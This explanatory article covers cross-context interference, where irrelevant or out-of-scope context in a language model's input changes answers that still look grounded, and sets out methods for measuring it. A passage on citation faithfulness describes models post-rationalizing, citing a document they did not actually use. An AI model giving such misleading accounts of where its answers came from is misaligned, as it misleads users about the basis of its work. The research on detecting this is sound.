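# Cross-context interference: how irrelevant or conflicting context changes language model answers that still look grounded

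## What is cross-context interference?

Cross-context interference happens when material in a language model's input changes an answer that it has no bearing on. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Its context is everything in the input when it answers, including instructions, the question, passages from a search, saved memories, files and earlier conversation. Most of this material is meant to change the answer, but some of it may be irrelevant to the question or concern a different person, year or contract. When that material affects the answer, readers often can't tell, because the answer still cites real documents.

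A model can also answer without such material, using its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date. This is one reason developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages that look relevant and places them in the context before the model answers.

### How the input comes together

A user may type a single line, but the software around the model sends much more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles the model's input. The input starts with a system message, descriptions of the available tools and a set of instructions. Next come notes on permissions, the user's standing instructions and a description of the working folder, followed by the user's message. If the model calls a tool to open a file, the software appends the contents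 and calls the model again. The software sends each new message with all the earlier ones, so the input keeps growing towards the limit of the context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words, stored as numbers) that one call to the model can hold. Before the input reaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item users cannot inspect.

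Saved memories also add context. In the simplest design, the software joins the full set of stored statements about the user, *M*, and the new question, *q*, as text, for instance with the memories as bullet points. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how assistants handle saved memories, writes this as *p* = [*M* ∥ *q*] and reports that many deployed systems work this way. Products differ in what they draw on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a Claude project uses its own memory and the user's memory from chats outside projects, but not the memory of other projects. A user who wants a project's memory fully separate has to turn off a setting.

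The model receives all the parts of its context as one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes how software converts a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", into a single run of tokens, usually with special markers where one speaker stops and another begins. In Codex, the role also indicates how much weight a message should have, with system messages ranked highest. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they don't isolate the messages from one another. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model doesn't inherently distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

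When a prompt contains two clients' files, a heading such as "Client B" is a clue about which client the text below it applies to, but the model may not use that clue well.

### Five kinds of context

Whether a passage should affect an answer depends on how the passage relates to the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides context into five kinds and illustrates them with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin".

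| Kind of context | Example | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains the correct answer |
| False | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Concerns the right country but gives a wrong answer |
| Related, about another case | "The capital of France is Paris." | True, and the same sort of fact, but about a different country |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | Makes sense, on an unrelated subject |
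| Random | "Calculator." | Makes no statement at all |

A gold passage is one that contains the correct answer. A distractor is one that does not help and may mislead. Engineers who build search systems call a distractor that closely resembles relevant material a hard negative, and a search step is most likely to return distractors of this kind. These labels depend on the question, so the sentence about Paris would be gold if somebody asked about France.

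Related material can help as well as interfere. In the older open-weight models that Kukreja and colleagues studied, the sentence about Paris raised the score of "Berlin", apparently because it demonstrated the sort of answer wanted, while the one about computers lowered it. A model is unlikely to mistake Paris for the capital of Germany, but a mix-up is more likely when the answer for the other case would also be believable for this one, as with last year's price or a namesake's date of birth.

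Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, give that situation an exact form. They treat each piece of context as a claim with two parts: a scope (the entity, time and place it is about) and a value. The claim is true if the value is right for the scope it states. It is in scope if that scope is the one in the question. Take a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. Call the scope in the question *s* and the correct wage *y*. Now change exactly one thing, say the date to January 1, 2016, to get another scope *s′* with a different wage *ℓ*. Three claims follow:

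- gold context, ⟨*s*, *y*⟩: the 2015 wage, given for 2015;
- out-of-scope context, ⟨*s′*, *ℓ*⟩: the 2016 wage, given for 2016;
- false context, ⟨*s*, *ℓ*⟩: the 2016 wage, given for 2015.

The value *ℓ* is the lure, the particular wrong answer that misleading context supports. Out-of-scope and false context carry the same lure here, so an experimenter can compare their effects on the same question. The false claim contradicts the gold context, but the out-of-scope claim does not, since both wages are correct for their own dates. A system that only looks for contradictions or falsehoods would find nothing wrong with the out-of-scope claim. Wang and colleagues also let the model choose "Insufficient information" instead of a wage. This reply, called an abstention, is the sensible response when the only wage in the context belongs to another year and the model has no reliable knowledge of its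 own.

False context only partly belongs to this subject. A wrong statement about the right case is, strictly, misinformation, because it applies to the question but the document is wrong. It matters here mainly as a comparison for interference, and because real document collections contain both misinformation and interfering context.

### Three meanings of "grounded"

People call an answer grounded when it rests on sources, and the word covers at least three properties that can come apart.

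The most familiar kind of grounding is support, which means that the source backs up the statement. When the source is the one cited, researchers call this citation correctness. Automatic citation checks usually test it with a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. This doesn't require knowing how the language model produced the answer.

A source can be accurate but not apply to the question because it concerns the wrong year or person, and an answer can still repeat it accurately. Wang and colleagues list applicability alongside truth as a condition that context must meet before it can support a correct answer.

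Origin concerns whether the source actually produced the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this citation faithfulness and set three conditions for it: the cited document must be among those the search step retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can therefore be correct, because the document supports the statement, without being faithful.

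In their example, again about the German capital, a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document, but it is a post-rationalization if the model answered from its training and then attached a document that happened to agree. Readers can't tell which happened from the answer, because it is identical in both cases. Post-rationalization can also produce a citation that doesn't support the answer, such as one to a document about Berlin's nightlife that contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't say it is the capital. Wallat and colleagues found evidence of post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG.

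Some earlier work used "faithfulness" to mean support, so a system with a high faithfulness score may have been tested for support but not for origin. None of the three properties guarantees truth. An answer can be about the right case, come from the document, and repeat it accurately, yet still be wrong because the document is false.

### An example with two contracts

Suppose an assistant holds the contracts of two clients. Client A's contract has a notice period of 30 days, and client B's has a notice period of 60. The two clauses are otherwise worded almost identically, so B's clause is a hard negative for any question about A. A user asks how much notice client A has to give.

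In the first case the assistant answers 60 days and cites B's contract. The citation correctly identifies the number's origin, but the contract doesn't apply because it belongs to someone else. Whether a citation check catches the error depends on what it tests. Wallat and colleagues note that a cited statement is often a fragment, sometimes a single word, that stands for a fuller claim. If the check compares the fragment "60 days' notice" with B's contract, the citation passes. If the check first expands the fragment to "client A must give 60 days' notice", the contract also fails to support the claim, and the check should flag the error.

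In the second case, the assistant answers 60 days and cites A's contract, which is the right document but says 30. Support fails, and an ordinary citation check catches the error. Origin also fails, because the 60 cannot have come from A's contract. B's contract is the likely source, although 60 days might also be a guess from training on thousands of similar agreements. To find out, one would remove B's contract and ask the question again. Comparing the answers to the same question with and without one piece of context is called a paired comparison.

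The third case is harder to spot. The user asks when A's contract would end if A gave notice on Monday, June 1, 2026. The assistant cites A's contract for a 30-day notice period and gives the end date as July 13. It counted 30 working days, ignoring public holidays, because it had saved a note that the team on B's project had agreed "days" means working days. A's project uses calendar days, so the right date is July 1. The citation is correct, since A's contract does set a 30-day notice period and is the contract the user asked about. The answer fails on origin, but only in part, because the date came from both A's contract and a note about B that the answer never mentions. The answer would still pass a citation check. To find the error, a person would have to recount the days by A's convention or run the question again without the note.

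*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel to the third case, called cross-user contamination, in which an assistant wrongly applies one user's valid local convention to another user through shared memory or history. In its example, several people share an assistant to query a database of patients. One user asks for a count of patients "last year" and correctly gets 0. A second user asks the same thing but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The assistant stores the exchange. When a third user asks about "last year", meaning the calendar year, the assistant wrongly answers 2 without mentioning the borrowed definition. The convention can also be a rule for handling data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, or a way of working, such as counting each patient once when the question calls for every visit.

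The sources a product displays may not include everything that influenced an answer. OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT lists under a personalized reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

### The names researchers use

No single name for these effects has taken hold, and "cross-context interference" is an umbrella over several lines of work that grew up separately.

Researchers mostly use the term "distraction" for the effect of irrelevant text. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, distinguishes distraction from contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor words that have already appeared in its context, even random ones. Distraction refers to the damage to the answer, which entrainment may partly cause.

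Knowledge conflict is a broader term that only partly overlaps with interference. It covers disagreement between the context and what a model learned in training, between passages in the context, and within the training knowledge itself. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look only at conflicts inside the context and still find six types, including differences in date, perspective and level of detail. Some conflicts are useful. If a newer passage corrects outdated training knowledge, the model's answer should change.

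Papers that use the term "context interference" do not always mean the same thing by it. *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the distracting effect of irrelevant information in the long inputs of models that search repeatedly. *Cartridges++* (2026), which concerns documents kept in compressed form for a model to use, counts context interference only if the model invents a quotation from an irrelevant document or treats that document as answering the question, not if it merely mentions the document. *When Context Sticks* (2026) uses "context stickiness" for interference between successive tasks in one input, and *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) uses "cross-user preference interference" for cases such as a coding assistant adopting another user's naming convention.

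Research on saved memories tends to use the term "leakage". Pulipaka and colleagues define cross-domain leakage as the inappropriate influence of a memory from one area of a user's life on an answer in another, where the memory is irrelevant to answering correctly. A memory from another area that helps the answer is not leakage. The term can be confused with its use in privacy research, where a leak means that a secret reached someone who should not have it. Here, the user may be the only person involved. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies such leakage as a form of over-personalization, along with a model's tendency to agree with the user's saved beliefs.

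These differences make the published figures hard to compare. Wang and colleagues count how often a model abandons a correct answer for the lure. Pulipaka and colleagues have another model rate how far the memories intruded on a five-point scale, so a reply can count as a failure even if every fact in it is right. In all these lines of work, interference can occur without anyone intending harm. This separates it from prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in the context to make the model do what the attacker wants.

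## How can one tell that a passage changed an answer?

The most direct evidence that a passage changed an answer comes from comparing the model's answers before and after adding, removing or editing only that passage.

The natural way to study interference is to start with a question the model gets right and add something to the context that shouldn't matter, such as another client's contract. Wallat and colleagues also used additions to look for post-rationalization, planting statements in unrelated documents to see whether the model would cite them. Removing passages is more suitable when an assistant with forty passages in its context has already given an odd answer and someone wants to know which passage caused it.

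Replacement keeps the passage and changes one fact in it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the context if the model gave the new value, and from training if it repeated the old one. They discarded cases where the answer contained both values or neither.

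### What has to stay the same

Only the passage being tested should change, but this is hard to arrange. Adding a passage also makes the input longer, moves later passages down and may renumber them, and any of these could affect the answer regardless of the passage's content. One remedy is to compare the passage with neutral text of the same length in the same place. When the test removes a passage instead, the comparison is to remove the same amount of unrelated text. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with long PDF documents, covering random lines as well as the lines that held the answer. Covering random lines alone had an effect of 3.7% to 10.1% across four models.

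When two passages appear together, the experimenter should test both orders, since order can also affect the answer. Wang and colleagues did this in *MisleadQA*, and they also sent every version as a separate request with no shared history.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

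Replacement avoids most of these problems, but the original value can remain elsewhere in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues first edited only the body of each passage. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give 2029 in its text, so a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title rather than recalled it from training. When they corrected this and excluded questions that contained the original value, the measured rate of answers from training fell by roughly half.

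The choice of replacement matters too, because a model can react to the edit itself. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, kept to the original date in 4.6% of the cases that could be decided when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. About a quarter of the answers from the larger Qwen2.5-14B included both values and an objection that the source looked wrong.

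### Counting the changes in 100 answers

In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The experimenter then adds a certain kind of misleading passage to each question and runs them all again.

| Without the passage | Correct with it | Not correct with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66 | 14 (10 lures, 4 abstentions) | 80 |
| Not correct | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

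Accuracy falls from 80% to 71% when the passage is added, so a report that gives only accuracy shows a loss of 9 points. But the model lost 14 of its 80 correct answers, or 17.5%. The drop in accuracy is smaller because the passage also happened to correct five wrong answers, which doesn't help someone who relied on one of the 14.

The lure rate is the share of those 80 good answers that moved to the lure:

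lure rate = (answers that moved from correct to the lure) / (answers correct without the passage) = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

Wang and colleagues count only the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. Ten lures out of 80 such questions is 12.5%. The same ten lures are 10% of all 100 questions, 34% of the 29 answers that were not correct with the passage, and 71% of the 14 lost answers, so the percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. Including the other 20 questions would also make the passage's effect harder to measure, because the model might have chosen the lure on some of them anyway.

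The denominator also varies by model. If a weaker model gets 40 questions right and the lure misleads it on 5 of them, it has the same 12.5% lure rate but half as many misled answers.

Abstentions need to be counted separately. Suppose the developer adds a warning to use only material that applies, and the 80 answers now split into 66 correct, 2 lures and 12 abstentions. The lure rate has dropped from 12.5% to 2.5%, but the warning hasn't recovered any of the 14 correct answers lost when the passage was added. The change may still well be an improvement, since a client who is wrongly told "60 days" may miss a deadline, whereas an abstention tells the client that the file doesn't settle the question and lets them look it up. If the developer also leaves abstentions out of the denominator, the model seems to be right on 66 of 68 questions, or 97%, when it was right on all 80 without the passage.

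### How much would have changed anyway?

Some of the 14 lost answers might have changed without any passage. Models often choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Outputs often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at this setting gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to an identical prompt about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Many of these differences may be only in wording.

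*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) repeats an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the numerical results depend slightly on the batch. These small differences matter most when no word is clearly the most probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

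The remedy is to run the unchanged prompt again, here the 80 questions without the passage, and count how many answers change. If 3 correct answers became wrong on the repeat, roughly 11 of the 14 losses could be attributed to the passage. The repeat has to cover the same 80 questions because selecting questions by a single correct answer includes some that the model got right by luck. A question that the model gets right half the time has an even chance of being among the 80, and then an even chance of being answered wrong on the next run, with or without the passage. Similarly, the model may have missed some of the other 20 questions by bad luck, so some of the five gains may not be due to the passage either.

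A second source of noise is the choice of questions, since another hundred would have given somewhat different totals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. If *A* is the score on a question *x*, then

Var(*A*) = Varₓ(E[*A* | *x*]) + Eₓ(Var[*A* | *x*])

Data noise comes from some questions being harder than others. Pairing, which means testing the same questions in both conditions, reduces it because a hard question is usually hard in both. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it.

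Wang considers two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and calculates how far apart their scores must be to differ significantly by the usual test. The gap must be 11 points with an unpaired analysis, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging. The same arithmetic applies to one model given two different contexts.

By this standard, the invented example is less conclusive than it looks. Fourteen answers changed from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the fall in accuracy could still be due to chance. The lure rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 22%. The better evidence against chance is that 10 of the 14 newly wrong answers gave the value the passage supported, since random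 variation would probably have produced more varied wrong answers.

### Removing parts of the context

With a finished answer and a long context, the experimenter wants to know which part mattered. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each part in turn and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Let *Q* be the question, *C* the context, *R* the original response and *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) the probability that the model produces that response. The influence of part *sᵢ* is then

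log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *sᵢ*, *Q*)

This takes one extra run for every part. In one of the test sets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the contexts were Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation, such as using a smaller model to discard parts that are unlikely to matter.

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many parts at once. It works as follows:

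1. Split the context into *d* parts, usually sentences, and draw a random list *v* of ones and zeros, where *vᵢ* = 1 means that part *i* stays. Each part has an even chance of staying.
2. Give the model only the parts that stay and compute *f*(*v*), the probability of the original response. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. Convert this probability to log-odds, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))]. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while log-odds have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
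4. Repeat for *n* random lists, then fit a linear model:

*g*(*v*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w_d v_d*

The weight *wᵢ* is the estimated influence of part *i*. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses *b* and the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/2*n*) Σⱼ [*g*(*v*ⱼ) − *b* − Σᵢ *wᵢvᵢ*ⱼ]² + λ Σᵢ |*wᵢ*|

The first part penalizes poor predictions, and the second penalizes large weights, pushing most of them to exactly zero. λ controls the strength of the second penalty. Having few nonzero weights suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why a small number of runs can be enough. In one case, 32 runs covered a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summarization with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024. Even with 32 runs, it matched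 or beat the alternatives, including one based on the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly the model links each word to earlier ones.

A high ContextCite weight means that a sentence in the context made the response more likely, though the sentence may not support the response. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should still get a high weight. But the method needs word-by-word probabilities, which the makers of closed frontier models mostly don't expose, and it takes 32 times as much computation as the original answer.

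The method can also miss indirect influence, because it scores each statement with the earlier part of the reply left in place. If a reply says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may find no source for the age. In the example of the two contracts, if the assistant had written "counting working days" before giving the wrong end date, the note from client B's project might get a high weight for that phrase and almost none for the date.

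### When two passages state the same fact

Removing one part at a time fails when another part contains the same information. Suppose two passages both state that the notice period is 60 days, and the model behaves like this:

| Passages in the context | Probability of answering "60 days" |
|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Only the first | 94% |
| Only the second | 94% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing either passage alone causes a drop of one point, so leave-one-out suggests that neither matters, although together they account for 90 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where an agent's measured contribution falls to zero when a clone can do its work.

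ContextCite does better here because some of its random subsets leave out both passages. When its linear model is fitted to these four rows without the penalty, each passage gets a weight of 2.94, half of their joint effect of 5.89 on the log-odds scale. But each passage then looks half as influential as it would if it were the only copy, and with five copies the share would be smaller still. The linear model also underestimates the probability of "60 days" with one passage left, predicting about 80% when the true figure is 94%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this problem when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the fitted model on some random removals that weren't used to fit it.

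In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested four models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-6.1 Sol) on facts that appear more than once in a long document, such as a chart value repeated in the text. They gave the models six pages that included a copy of the fact. When they covered only the location that the test's makers had marked as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, 20% to 53% did. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share fell from 94% to 53%.

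They also ran ContextCite with Qwen3-4B. When a copy was present, the marked passage scored about a third as much as a passage without copies, while all the copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies. These results rest on 25 to 32 correct answers per model, from facts chosen because they had copies. Copies are common enough to matter, though. In one standard test of long documents, about a fifth of the questions had a copy outside the marked source, as did more than half of those about financial reports.

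Business files and saved memories probably contain many duplicates too, since people attach the same contract to several emails and assistants may save the same preference twice. A user who deletes one memory and sees no change can't conclude that its content was harmless. A better test is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model find the copies automatically, and for three of the four models this recovered 78% of the effect of covering every known copy. Removing every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

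Another way around the problem is to replace the value everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues argue that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, while changing the value forces the model to choose between the context and what it learned in training. They tested how well various methods could identify the answers that their replacement test had traced to training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six small models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

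Leave-one-out can also overstate a passage's effect. The wrong end date depended on both client A's contract and the note about B's working days. Removing either would change the date, so each would appear responsible for the whole effect.

### Probabilities, answers and judges

These removal methods measure probabilities, while the 100-question example counts final answers, so they can give different results. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the lure from 1% to 40% while the right answer stays ahead at 55%. At temperature zero the answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers shows no effect. At a higher temperature, the user might get the lure two times in five. Conversely, if two answers are almost tied, a passage that shifts each one's probability by one percentage point can change the final answer.

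Probabilities are more sensitive than final answers, and they allow finer measures, such as a score for how strongly an irrelevant passage distracts a model. But final answers are closer to what users experience. A good evaluation would report both where it can.

The result also depends on where in the answer one measures. A sentence may have a dozen tokens, only one of which carries the disputed number, so averaging over all of them dilutes the effect. Abbas and colleagues compared probabilities with and without the context at that one token and reached an average score of 0.79 on the same scale, against about 0.7 for whole sentences. They concede that this signal mostly reflects information the model already had, rather than the information it used to answer.

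When answers are free text, someone has to judge whether two replies really differ, or whether a memory intruded. Researchers often use another model as the judge, and its errors affect the result. Yuan and colleagues asked two small open models whether a passage by itself established a given fact. Compared with human reviewers' judgments, one model's yes answers were correct 78% of the time, but it found only 58% of the passages that did establish the fact. For the other model, the figures were 65% and 87%.

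Human judgment doesn't settle every case either. Three annotators agreed with the automatic labels of Abbas and colleagues 77% to 82% of the time, and with one another 75% to 81% of the time. In most of the disagreements, a model had repeated the planted false value, and the annotators tended to attribute it to the model's own error even though the value was in the passages.

The rule for counting failures can change a result as much as the judge does. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues generate three replies to each case about irrelevant memories, and the case fails if any reply scores 3 or more on the judge's five-point scale. If each reply fails independently with probability *p*, a case fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, so a model that fails in 20% of its replies would fail 49% of the cases. If the same cases failed every time, the two rates would be equal. A reported 49%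 could therefore correspond to a failure rate of about 20% to 49% among individual replies. The rule suits a test of whether a failure can happen at all, but it exaggerates how often a user would see one. It also magnifies chance failures and the judge's mistakes, so a comparison run without the memories would need to use the same rule.

### When the steps change but the answer doesn't

An AI agent takes many steps before it answers, such as opening files, running code and passing results to other agents. Altered context can change those steps without changing the answer. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) studied this with 614 pairs of runs on 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical problems that often come with attached files. The models were GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. In each pair, one run used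 the clean material and the other used a damaged version, for example with swapped table columns, misread characters or irrelevant extra columns. Most of the damage was to relevant material, so the figures below don't measure cross-context interference, but the same method can be used to study it.

The researchers held the agents' roles, prompts, tools, stopping rules and random seeds fixed, and set the temperature to zero. They reduced each run to a sequence of steps, ignoring the wording. To compare two runs, they counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, then divided by the length of the longer sequence to get a distance between 0 (identical) and 1. As a baseline, they ran 20 of the clean tasks five times each. The median distance between repeats was 0 and the mean 0.05, so large differences in the damaged runs are unlikely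 to be chance. The baseline doesn't cover the answers, some of which may have varied even without the damage.

In 40.3% of the damaged runs, the steps diverged but the outcome matched the clean run. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, though the matching outcome is correct only if the clean run was correct. In one such case, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells increased the number of steps from three to nine without changing the result. Both the steps and the outcome changed in 39.9% of runs, and neither changed in 4.5%. The remaining 15.3% took nearly the same steps but reached a different outcome. In one of these, a watermark on an image led the agents to leave entries out of a list of fractions, although they called the same tools in the same order as in the clean run.

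Comparing only the final answers would classify the recovered runs as unaffected, even though they used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean runs. Monitoring only for unusual steps or rising token use would miss the runs where the answer changed without visible disruption, since their median token use was the same as that of the clean runs.

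## How much does irrelevant text change answers?

The effect of irrelevant text on answers ranges from negligible to severe, depending mostly on how closely it resembles text that would answer the question. Researchers have measured this effect with single sentences, passages returned by a search and documents thousands of words long, nearly always on models that have since been replaced.

### One extra sentence

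In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a sentence irrelevant to the answer to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. They varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences to make 58,052 versions, and tested 4,000 of them.

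When the prompt included one example worked out step by step, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. For text-davinci-003, accuracy fell from 80% to 68.4%. The topic of the added sentence mattered most. Code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of the problems when the sentence was about something else, such as a shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on the problem's topic. Sentences that mentioned people from the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about other people, while the size of the numbers mattered less.

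The errors didn't always come from using the irrelevant number. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model had Maria buying soap every 10 months and answered $960. With another, it repeated the sentence about the neighbor and left the 10 out of its arithmetic, but still gave a wrong answer, $96, which a count of only the errors that use the irrelevant number would miss.

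Shi and colleagues also report that code-davinci-002 answered every tested version correctly for only 6% of the problems. Like the rule in *PersistBench*, this measure is strict, since each problem had about 40 versions and one wrong answer was enough to fail it.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found the same weakness with tighter controls in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of the reasoning steps, which let them choose exactly where to attach each distractor. Irrelevant context affected both the steps the models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic.

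### Can random text help?

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that some irrelevant text helps a model in RAG. The study tested four small models (Llama2-7B, Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2) on questions that people had typed into Google, supplying passages from Wikipedia with each question. Related passages that lacked the answer (hard negatives) lowered accuracy, but adding passages picked at random from a set of 21 million raised it by as much as 35% in relative terms.

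Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment with Llama2 and MPT and got the same result. In the original set-up, models were told to answer in at most five tokens, and the software cut off every reply after 15. Chat models also received plain text, without the usual markers between the instruction and the reply. A model that began with a few introductory words could be cut off before it reached the answer and be marked wrong. They found that cut-off and malformed replies accounted for a substantial share of the errors.

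Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the restrictive instructions. Accuracy without the random passages rose, and adding them helped less or not at all. They also tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The benefit disappeared in several of these newer models and was much weaker in Llama-3. It seems the random passages had mostly compensated for limitations in the experimental setup. The harm from passages that resemble the question is better established than the benefit of random ones.

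### Scoring a passage's power to mislead

"Irrelevant" and "relevant" are crude labels if one irrelevant passage does nothing and another changes the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced them with a score between 0 and 1. They first discard any passage that contains the correct answer or from which a classifier can infer it. They then give the model the question and one remaining passage, with instructions to answer only from the passage and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, the distracting effect is

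DE_*q*(*p*) = 1 − *P*(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

The passage never contains the answer, so the model should always abstain. A score near 0 means the model would almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 means it would almost certainly answer anyway. Calculating the score takes little compute because it requires only the probability the model assigns to the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

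One test question asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. A passage about a later English version, which began on the same channel on September 29, 2007, scored 1.0 with all seven models tested. When Llama-3.2-3B received this passage along with the gold passage, it answered 2007.

The models were 2024 versions of Llama, Falcon and Qwen, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Amiraz and colleagues found very high correlations between the models' rankings of passages, and argue that a passage's power to distract depends little on the model. They are probably right about the ranking, but a passage's score can differ widely between models. One passage called it a misconception that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 1.00 with Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.04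 with Llama-3.3-70B. A passage can mislead a small model even by denying a wrong answer. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the gold passage beside this one gave the correct film, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

To see whether the score predicts real errors, the researchers placed a second passage beside the gold one and averaged accuracy over both orders. Passages that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Passages that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. That drop was smallest for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, which fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, and greatest for Qwen-2.5-3B, which fell from 80.9% to 69.4%. These are net changes, so the number of correct answers lost may be somewhat higher.

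The score can mislead when a model disregards the instruction and answers from its training, because any passage will then score high, even one the model ignored. Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain regardless of the passage. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, where the problem would affect all of them about equally. But their cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 apply across questions, so some passages may be labeled "hard" only because the model would have answered the question with any passage. Such mislabeling would probably make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

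### Why better search returns more harmful distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted language models most, on average, when they came from the top of the search results, and that the effect fell steadily further down. Search ranks passages by how well they seem to match the question, so an irrelevant passage can only reach the top by looking like an answer. That resemblance can also mislead the model.

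Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them by relevance. In these tests, the reranker reordered the first 20 results. The irrelevant passages in the top positions were then more distracting on average, because both the initial search and the reranker had ranked them highly.

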